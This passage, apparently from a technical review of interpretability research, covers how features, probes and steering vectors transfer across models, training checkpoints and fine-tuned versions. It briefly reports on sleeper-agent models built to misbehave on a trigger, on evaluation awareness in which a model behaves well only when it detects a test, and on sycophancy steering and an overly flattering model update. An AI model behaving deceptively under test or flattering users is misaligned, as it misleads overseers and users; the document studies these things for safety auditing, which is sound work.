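To find the corresponding circuit in Mamba, the team replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a text in which the earlier words were different. If the model then became less confident in the right word, that path mattered. Mamba also combined the two neighbouring words and retrieved the result later, but it stored the combined information in its state one token after "Potter", using a short convolution that mixes the activations of adjacent tokens. The circuit therefore has the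 same role in both architectures, but Mamba has no attention heads, so a researcher could not find the circuit there by looking for them. The team has not measured the similarity numerically, and a single well-known circuit is a small sample.

### Whether matched features are arranged alike

Features in two models may fire on the same inputs but be arranged differently. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features across models by how they fire, then compared how the paired features' decoder directions are arranged in each model.

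They used two measures. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the minor directions in each set, then finds the combinations of the remaining axes that correlate most strongly across the pairs. Its score is the average of these correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two features within each model and checks whether the distances rank in the same order in both models. SVCCA allows one set to be stretched relative to the other, but RSA is stricter because stretching changes distances.

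A middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, while random pairings of the same features averaged 0.009. Their RSA score was 0.195, with a random average of about 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but RSA would be 1 if one set of features were a rotated copy of the other, because rotation preserves every distance. The low RSA score may partly reflect bad pairings. Even so, the results fit a shared arrangement that allows stretching better than they fit a pure rotation.

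These scores apply only to selected features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs whose features had no word in common among the tokens that activated them most, and cases where several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. The 0.70 therefore describes how features with recognisable counterparts are arranged, not the share of features that two models have in common.

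Among the selected features, groups with related meanings often matched too. In one comparison of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In a comparison of two generations of Gemma, features for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shuffled pairs score higher in these groups than in the full set because a small number of points is easier to align.

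Lan and colleagues also compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version whose weights were random except for its token embeddings. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This is better evidence than shuffling alone that the shared arrangement comes from training. But the SAEs in this test were trained on only 100 million tokens, and other comparisons with such SAEs kept only 2% to 4% of pairs, so the gap is small. SAEs trained with two different seeds on the same Pythia-70M scored only 0.376 on average when compared layer by layer, so a low score between two models may be due to poorly trained SAEs. Lan and colleagues describe their results as evidence for weak universality.

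### Fitting a rotation between two training runs

If two runs differ mainly by a rotation, researchers should be able to find the rotation and undo it. McCann tried this with nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on the first copy failed on the others. From the third layer onward, its explained variance was negative, so it reconstructed the activations less accurately than always returning their average would have.

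The correction starts with one batch of text. Let each row of $X_1$ hold the first model's activations for one token, and let the same row of $X_2$ hold the second model's activations for that token. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the matrix

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \|X_2 O - X_1\|$$

where $O$ may rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. Multiplying the second model's activations by $R$ expresses them in the first model's axes. After this step, the first model's SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other models' activations.

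The rotations looked random. For an orthogonal matrix of size $d$, the squared distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, is

$$\|R - I\|^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

A random rotation in many dimensions has a trace close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. For Pythia-70M's 512 activations, this is 32.00, and the measured average was 31.99. McCann also found no detectable difference between the angles by which the matrices rotate the space and those of random rotations, so the runs had no common orientation.

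The recovered reconstruction is less convincing evidence that individual features match. In the bracket-tracking networks, McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same average and spread as the real activations, and the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well will also reconstruct another model's activations once their overall spread is aligned, even if the features differ.

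Firing patterns are a better test. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity on the first model and on another was at most 0.08 before rotation. After rotation, the average was between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation accounts for much of the difference between runs, but many features still behave differently once it is applied.

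The similarity McCann found between SAE decoders is poor evidence for the stronger claim that features keep the same direction. When each run had its own SAE, the best matches between decoder columns had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers, with no rotation applied. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders do not. But a random rotation of the activations should also rotate the decoder columns, leaving best matches near 0.18, the level expected by chance with about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions. Shared starting weights could explain the high similarity, because the SAEs were trained and tested on only about 65,000 tokens per model, too few to move a dictionary far from where it started.

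McCann also applied steering vectors from one run to another without rotating them. In the bracket-tracking networks, the outcome depended on how far the shared output weights fixed the relevant direction:

- A vector for nesting depth worked about equally well in both networks, because the same output weights read depth from the same direction in each.
- A vector that suppressed the network's signal for invalid brackets needed about four times the strength to have the same effect.
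- A vector for closing brackets disrupted the second network at a strength that had no effect on the first.

In the Pythia models, which share no weights, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers all changed the second model's predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiment measured only the size of the changes, not their direction. A positive-sentiment vector may have made the second model's predictions negative or simply disrupted them.

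McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model. That follows from the geometry, and the study shows that rotation works for SAEs, but the steering experiments used only unrotated vectors. The largest models in the study have about 70 million parameters, and a rotation can only connect models with the same number of activations.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

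A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one list of features, with each feature having its own direction in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied the method to models with different architectures. Most earlier published uses compared a model with its own fine-tuned version.

The crosscoder receives the activations of both models, $h^A$ and $h^B$, for the same piece of text. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages their outputs to decide which features are active:

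$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^A h^A + W_{\text{enc}}^B h^B\big)\Big)$$

BatchTopK keeps the strongest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from one token to the next. Two decoders then use the same list $z$ to rebuild each model's activations:

$$\hat h^A = W_{\text{dec}}^A\, z, \qquad \hat h^B = W_{\text{dec}}^B\, z$$

Training reduces the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Feature $i$ has a direction $d_i^A$ in one model and $d_i^B$ in the other. These directions can point anywhere and even have different numbers of entries, because they are linked only by the text on which the feature is active.

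Models from different developers often divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another uses "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the shorter stretch of text until it matched the other, then compared the activations at the last token of each. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

To find out whether a feature belongs to one model or both, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm is

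$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

If both directions have length 1, the result is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the length is 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B, the result is 0.9 and the feature is mostly specific to model A. If model B does not use the feature at all, the result is 1.

The crosscoder's training objective makes features exclusive to one model hard to find. Suppose a shared feature reduces the error in each of two models by 1, while an exclusive feature reduces it by 1.5 in one model only. The shared feature reduces the total error by 2, so training favors it when the number of active features is limited. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, crosscoders consistently learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones. In their comparison of two real models, even the 500 features most specific to the first model had an average relative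 norm of only 0.89.

Their alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary before training into features for model A only, features for model B only, and features shared by both. A feature reserved for A is neither computed from B's activations nor used to reconstruct them, so its direction in B has length zero. Training therefore does not push it to be useful to both models. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

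Reserving space for exclusive features tends to produce more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. But it also usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. Some of these features represented shared concepts, and others matched no known concept. A fixed share makes such errors likely, because even two identical models would each get about 6,550 reserved features. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the trade worthwhile for safety audits, since an auditor can test and reject a false alarm but may never learn of a missed feature.

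### What the Llama–Qwen comparison found

The first real comparison was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, two chat models with about 8 billion parameters each. The crosscoders were trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder, so reserving features for each model did not worsen reconstruction.

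Jiralerspong and Bricken first checked whether the shared features really corresponded. They took a steering vector that made Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. They had found this vector without using the crosscoder, and no single crosscoder feature had a similarity to it above 0.38. To translate it, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector, then averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

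$$v^{\text{Qwen}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^{\text{Qwen}}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the similarity between feature $i$'s Llama direction and the original vector. They then rescaled the result to the original length. When they added the translated vector to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This is direct evidence of the same role in behaviour, which matching by firing patterns cannot provide. It doesn't show that the two models differ only by a rotation, because a crosscoder can pair directions without preserving the angles between them.

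One of the features reserved for Qwen controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda-like text, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. A feature reserved for Llama made it assert American superiority. A standard crosscoder trained on the same models found only one broad version of the Chinese political feature and rated it as less exclusive to Qwen.

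The DFC labels features as exclusive by design, so the label needs an independent check. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations and used it to carry each feature into the other model. They then steered both models and had an AI judge rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. They subtracted the rating from 6, so a feature whose effect did not carry over at all scored 5, as all the political features did. In another test, with 30 prompts, the broad Chinese political feature and the American one each had a strong effect in their own model and almost none in the other.

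The result is about the models' internal directions rather than their knowledge, since Llama can represent the Communist Party's positions without having a direction that works like Qwen's. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that no counterpart exists, because a linear map might miss one that is spread over several features or takes a nonlinear form.

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further, revealed a feature the researchers had not expected, which controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model attempted requests it would normally decline, though it mostly invented the requested text.

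Most features that the DFC labelled as exclusive, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the crosscoder's seed. In three runs on Llama and Qwen, the broad Chinese political feature appeared every time, but the American one and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder can therefore miss a real difference between two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken propose the method as a first screen, which gives auditors a list of possible differences to confirm by steering and other tests.

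## What happens to features when a model is fine-tuned or updated

An updated model starts from the old model's weights and axes, so researchers can apply the old model's dictionary, probe or steering vector to it without translation and measure how much worse the tool works. The drop in performance depends partly on how much training the update involved, which varies enormously. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines two models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One was trained in a single pass over a small set of examples of a preferred conversational tone, while the other was pretrained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, much of it code.

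### Features within one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. Comparing checkpoints shows how features change when the design, the data source and the starting weights stay the same. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each crosscoder has one list of features shared by all its checkpoints and a separate decoder for each checkpoint.

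The training objective penalises long decoder columns, so a feature's column shrinks towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature contributes nothing. The column's length at a checkpoint therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

Most features followed one of two paths. Some existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128 of 143,000, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most of this second group lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Since 11 of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that forms at that step can appear in at most 21, so one that lasts for more than 60% survives almost to the end of training.

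Feature directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned so sharply that their old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. After that they rotated gradually, and their final directions still resembled those just after the turn. Complex features tended to appear later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help a model continue a repeated phrase appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

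Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found much less persistence with a different method. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched features whose firing patterns had a correlation of at least 0.5. Only about 50 features in each model stayed matched in at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. Each method is biased towards the result it gave. A crosscoder uses one list of feature strengths for every checkpoint, which favours features that persist. Separate SAEs find partly different features even when trained on the same checkpoint, so a feature that a later SAE misses looks like one that disappeared.

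The 50 or so lasting features mattered to the models' predictions. Removing all 51 of them from Pythia-160M raised its prediction loss by 0.90 nats, while removing 52 narrower features had almost no effect. The difference was smaller in Pythia-410M, where removing the lasting features raised the loss by 0.52 nats and removing the narrower ones raised it by 0.24. By step 1,000 of training, the inputs that made the lasting features fire were largely settled, but the features' directions were not. Replacing their final decoder directions in Pythia-160M with the ones from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features altogether. A label for such a feature could therefore stay correct even if a steering vector made from its early direction became useless.

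Features can also change while a model's performance stays the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until the end, at 286 billion. The researchers estimated the effect $E_c$ of removing each feature at checkpoint $c$, then calculated that checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

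$$s_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{c'}|}$$

A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of its influence of 0.00 at 1 billion tokens, 0.18 at 4 billion and 0.82 at 286 billion, so most of it came after accuracy had levelled off. A feature for compound nouns in scientific writing had an effect only at 4 billion tokens. The two later checkpoints shared most of the important features, but many belonged mainly to one of them. An unchanged benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model still uses the same features.

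### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

The most direct way to test whether an SAE still works after fine-tuning is to train it on the base model and run it on the fine-tuned version, as Connor Kissane and colleagues did in 2024. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises their results. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. On the first version of Google's Gemma 2B, however, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

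A course project from the same year, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, repeated the test with Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code.

| Model that the base SAE reads | Explained variance | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B, base | 0.97 | 0.51 |
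| Gemma 2B, Python | −10.27 | 4.21 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than eleven times the variation in the activations, so the dictionary was useless for reconstructing them. Kissane and colleagues had traced the problem to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions. The Python model had started from the chat version, so it had gone through two rounds of changes. Comparing activations gave some warning of the failure, since the average cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for Mistral but 0.67 for Gemma. Two pairs are too few to establish the similarity below which a dictionary fails. Kissane and colleagues also found that they could repair a failed dictionary by training it further on the new model, which took fairly little compute.

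How a developer changes the weights can matter more than how many weights change. Borobia and colleagues applied Google's published SAEs to pruned models. When they removed half the weights in Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, which chooses weights partly by the size of the activations they multiply, explained variance fell only from 98.9% to 97.6%. When they instead removed the half with the smallest values, explained variance fell to 92.3%, and the average number of active features dropped from 11.4 to 4.5.

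How well SAEs transfer can also depend on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested them on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked on the instruction-tuned version except at the deepest layer tested, where inserting them harmed the model's predictions more than inserting SAEs trained on the tuned version.

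A feature's role can change even when a dictionary still reconstructs activations well. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. According to Tsatsos, dictionaries trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse, and the dictionaries' features remained relevant but fired in different patterns. *Feature Drift* suggests monitoring how existing features change, because a search for new ones may miss much of what fine-tuning does.

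*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B left the raw activations similar, but the base SAE's feature readings diverged sharply. A threshold can produce this effect. Suppose a feature has the encoder row (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −1.9. Activations of (1.2, 1.6) give it a strength of 0.1. If fine-tuning shifts them to (1.1, 1.55), the strength falls to 0 and the feature switches off, although the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations is above 0.999. Some features that appear to change after an update may therefore have already been close to their thresholds.

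### Moving steering vectors between relatives

Steering is a stricter test than reconstruction, because the new model has to respond to an old direction in the old way. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a set of steering vectors, one for each layer, that improved a model's scores on mathematics problems. The model's own weights did not change. They then inserted the vectors into related models of the same size and calculated a normalised gain:

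$$g = \frac{S_{\text{borrowed}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S$ is the model's average score with borrowed vectors, with no vectors, or with vectors trained on that model. If a model scores 20 with no vectors, 40 with its own and 30 with borrowed ones, the gain is 0.5. A negative gain means the borrowed vectors lowered the model's score.

| Vectors trained on | Vectors used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
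|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions, but the table supports a weaker claim. Thirteen of the 14 transfers helped, but ten of them achieved less than half the gain of the model's own vectors, and the median was about a third. Vectors from a base model worked fairly well in its instruction-tuned version, with gains of 0.55 to 0.94, while vectors from the instruction-tuned version achieved only 0.28 to 0.38 in the base model. This is encouraging for reusing tools after an update, since updates usually go from base to instruction-tuned models.

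Some of the transferred benefit may have little to do with reasoning. When the researchers trained a vector only for the last layer of the 7B math model, the vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's gain. A related model could benefit from the same opening word even if fine-tuning had changed how it represents mathematics.

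### Whether probes keep their accuracy

Tsatsos tested whether probes still work after a model is updated. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe to detect harmful requests and applied it unchanged to two models built on that base, the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses alarming words in both harmful requests and harmless ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The table gives the AUROC of each old probe and of a new one trained on the updated model.

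| Base model | Old probe on base | Old probe on distilled | New probe on distilled | Old probe on chat | New probe on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes' scores fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose. Retraining would have raised scores by 0.006 to 0.033. On a second set of 2,474 prompts from other sources, the old probes' scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

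The probes still worked even though the models' activations had shifted. Tsatsos measured the "safety direction", which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and found that the updates had rotated it by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weight vector, so movement at right angles to that vector has no effect. If a 30-degree rotation had turned the two groups of prompts directly away from the probe, the probe would have kept cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between them. On the distilled models the probes kept 88% to 98%, in each case more than the angle predicted. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts. The angle between old and new directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and testing the probe on labelled prompts is more reliable.

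AUROC can miss an important kind of failure because it depends only on how the prompts rank. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a deployed monitor with a fixed threshold can flag more prompts. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. An operator who checked only AUROC would conclude that the probe still worked, even though the monitor was blocking more harmless requests.

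These results come from two families of open models and one distillation recipe, and Tsatsos ran the chat models without their usual chat format. The results also don't cover reinforcement learning. The public checkpoints that others had trained with reinforcement learning from these base models had changed too little to test the probes, with activations at a cosine similarity of 0.9998 or more to the originals. A developer that uses much more reinforcement learning could change the activations more.

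Other work shows that some types of probe transfer to later checkpoints better than others. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of a model to predict its performance on benchmark tasks, then applied them to later checkpoints. One design, trained at step 200,000 of the open model OLMo3-7B, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

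Retraining a linear probe takes little computation. The developer runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the new model, records the activations and refits the probe. Getting the labelled prompts can be harder. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) lists cases where the original examples have been deleted, cannot be transferred because of privacy rules, or belong to an outside vendor. It found that the simplest probes, which use only the difference between the average activations of two groups, transferred best between models when no new labels were available.

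Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make probes less dependent on a model's axes. They choose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by its angle to every anchor:

$$r_k(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_k)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_k)\|}$$

where $g$ joins the activations from all layers into one list and $a_k$ is the $k$-th anchor. A rotation that affects every text equally leaves these angles unchanged. The researchers trained harmful-request probes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on examples of refusals. Probes that read the angles kept more of their accuracy than ordinary probes did.

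The same approach can work between separately trained models. Ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations, did no better than chance, while angle-based probes transferred strongly. But they can also fail without warning. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUROC of only about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. A probe trained on that model reached 0.785, so the information was present in the model.

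### Isolating what fine-tuning changed

Reuse tests measure how much worse an old tool works on an updated model, while model diffing looks for the particular features that account for the difference between the models. Comparing two independently trained SAEs is a poor way to find these features, because many would fail to match even if the models were identical. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced stage-wise model diffing in 2024 to avoid this problem. The method trains a single SAE on the original model, then continues training copies of it on the fine-tuned model or the fine-tuning data. The copies keep the same feature numbering, so researchers can follow each feature from one stage to the next and measure how far its direction rotates.

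The stages separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. Fine-tuning usually brings both, and new text alone can make an SAE's features change direction. If a feature hardly moves when researchers train the SAE on the new text with the old model, but changes direction sharply when they switch to the new model, the new weights are the likelier cause. Researchers can check the result by running the two steps in the opposite order. *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Soligo, Read and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the approach on a language model with 33 million parameters, replacing the SAEs with crosscoders that covered all the model's layers.

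Researchers at Anthropic first applied the method to "sleeper agents", models that they had trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. These models are a useful test because the researchers know what they changed, but the test may be too easy. Training on one narrow behaviour can leave an unusually strong trace in a model's activations, whereas ordinary chat training mixes many changes together.

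A crosscoder compares the two models in one step, and the relative lengths of a feature's two decoder directions suggest whether both models use it. Early crosscoders penalised those lengths, however, and the penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. For each model, the crosscoder chooses a contribution $p$ that minimises

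$$(\text{strength} - p)^2 + 0.4\,p$$

The best value is 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative decoder norm is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0) = 1, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model also has it.

Julian Minder and colleagues identified this problem in 2025, when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They also found that the penalty can mislead in a second way. A crosscoder may represent a concept with one feature in the chat model and other features in the base model, which makes the chat model's feature look new. To catch both errors, they measured how much each supposedly new feature could help reconstruct the base model's activations. Many of the features that the standard crosscoder had classed as new were present in both models. Switching to the BatchTopK rule, which needs no such penalty, removed most of the errors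 and left a more reliable set of chat-specific features. Jiralerspong and Bricken followed them in using BatchTopK.

The correction also matters for the pretraining studies by Ge and colleagues and by Bayazit and colleagues. Both penalised decoder length, so a feature that seems absent at an early checkpoint may have been present but weak. Ge and colleagues checked decoder lengths against the results of linear probes. Bayazit and colleagues relied mainly on each feature's estimated effect on the task. That estimate is harder to distort in this way, but it can still miss a feature whose decoder has shrunk to zero.

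Comparisons of base and fine-tuned models suggest that fine-tuning often puts existing features to new uses. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders to study models fine-tuned on written reasoning, and found that training had repurposed some features shared with the base model and suppressed some that only the base model used. The paper links these changes to the models' better reasoning and worse general performance. For an auditor, a repurposed feature may be more dangerous than a new one, because its old label still looks valid.

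### Tracking features in released models

Developers are better placed than outside researchers to make such comparisons because they have every checkpoint. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety testing, to track how evaluation awareness emerged during training. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Checkpoints from one training run are the easiest case for tracking features, since they all descend from the same weights.

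Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the technique might have caught a problem with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which made the model excessively flattering. Comparing the update with the previous version might have revealed the change even if nobody had thought to test for flattery. Nobody has shown that this would have worked, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering experiments confirm that crosscoders can pair up directions that control flattery in two models.

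None of these studies follows features from one generation of a frontier model to a separately trained successor. The nearest comparisons pair open models from different developers, or models of different sizes within one family. Bakker and Louizos, for instance, transferred a probe for the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 70-billion-parameter one. The transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Outside researchers cannot run the same experiment on two generations of Claude, GPT or Gemini, because it requires both models' activations, which the companies do not release.

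## Whether larger models are measurably harder to interpret

A successor is usually larger than the model it replaces, so researchers have to deal with its size as well as its new axes. They might be able to identify the roles of fewer of its parts, or they might understand every part but find too many involved in each answer. The lower overlap between repeated SAEs on Llama 3 8B doesn't show whether either happens, because the dictionary was larger as well as the model.

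### Early comparisons across sizes

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, reports an early test of how well people can predict what activates a network's individual units. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data. No model did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and the newest ones seemed to do worse.

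GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the image model whose neurons convinced many researchers that superposition occurs, because they respond to unrelated things. Its good result is less surprising given that the participants never had to explain a unit. Someone who notices that a unit responds more to fur than to metal will often pick the right image without knowing what the unit does.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024) examines whole circuits for simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Small and large models often used the same algorithm and the same types of components, but larger models tended to use larger circuits. An explanation of a small model's circuit can therefore apply in outline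 to a larger model, though there are more components to explain. The tasks were easy enough for fairly small models, so the study provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in large ones.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the outlook is much better than researchers had feared. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that presented InceptionV1's neurons as evidence for superposition, but now thinks that interpretation was wrong.

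The famous neuron that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Researchers had studied it partly through feature visualization, in which a program starts from a meaningless image and adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026) that the model's training data contained many cats and dogs. The program could therefore raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, which researchers mistook for what the neuron detects.

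Cammarata's team changed the method by forcing the program to follow the same internal route that real images take through the network, and by also looking for images that push the neuron's activation far below zero. By this account, the neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the spray from fireboats activate it, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. This explanation is better than the old one because it covers images that are neither cats nor cars.

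The other classic example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The 2020 article interpreted this as the network storing the car signal in a spare combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides, and they pass this information to both the car and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that shows the same kind of hiding.

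Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition for explaining why neurons have several roles. In this account, a neuron develops new roles from its earlier ones during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Such an account is risky because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts. Leiphone describes a neuron that might start with rapeseed flowers, move on to yellow things and end with broccoli. An explanation devised after seeing both ends of the chain is weak evidence. Observing the steps in order is better evidence. Cammarata did this by retraining the original InceptionV1 design and tracking its least legible neurons through training. The neurons expanded to neighbouring concepts rather than adding unrelated ones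 at random.

### Retraining the same network at other sizes

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 to find out why its deep layers in general had seemed so hard to interpret, which rereading two examples could not show. The new network had the same size and training data, but included architectural changes that developers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to between 99% and 100%.

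This comparison supports the claim that design affects legibility. The problem disappeared with no added neurons, so a lack of neurons cannot explain it. The result fits less well with the human study, in which newer designs did no better than the 2014 one. But the two measured different things. Participants in the human study predicted which images a unit preferred, while Cammarata's team used better tools to judge whether a neuron had a coherent role.

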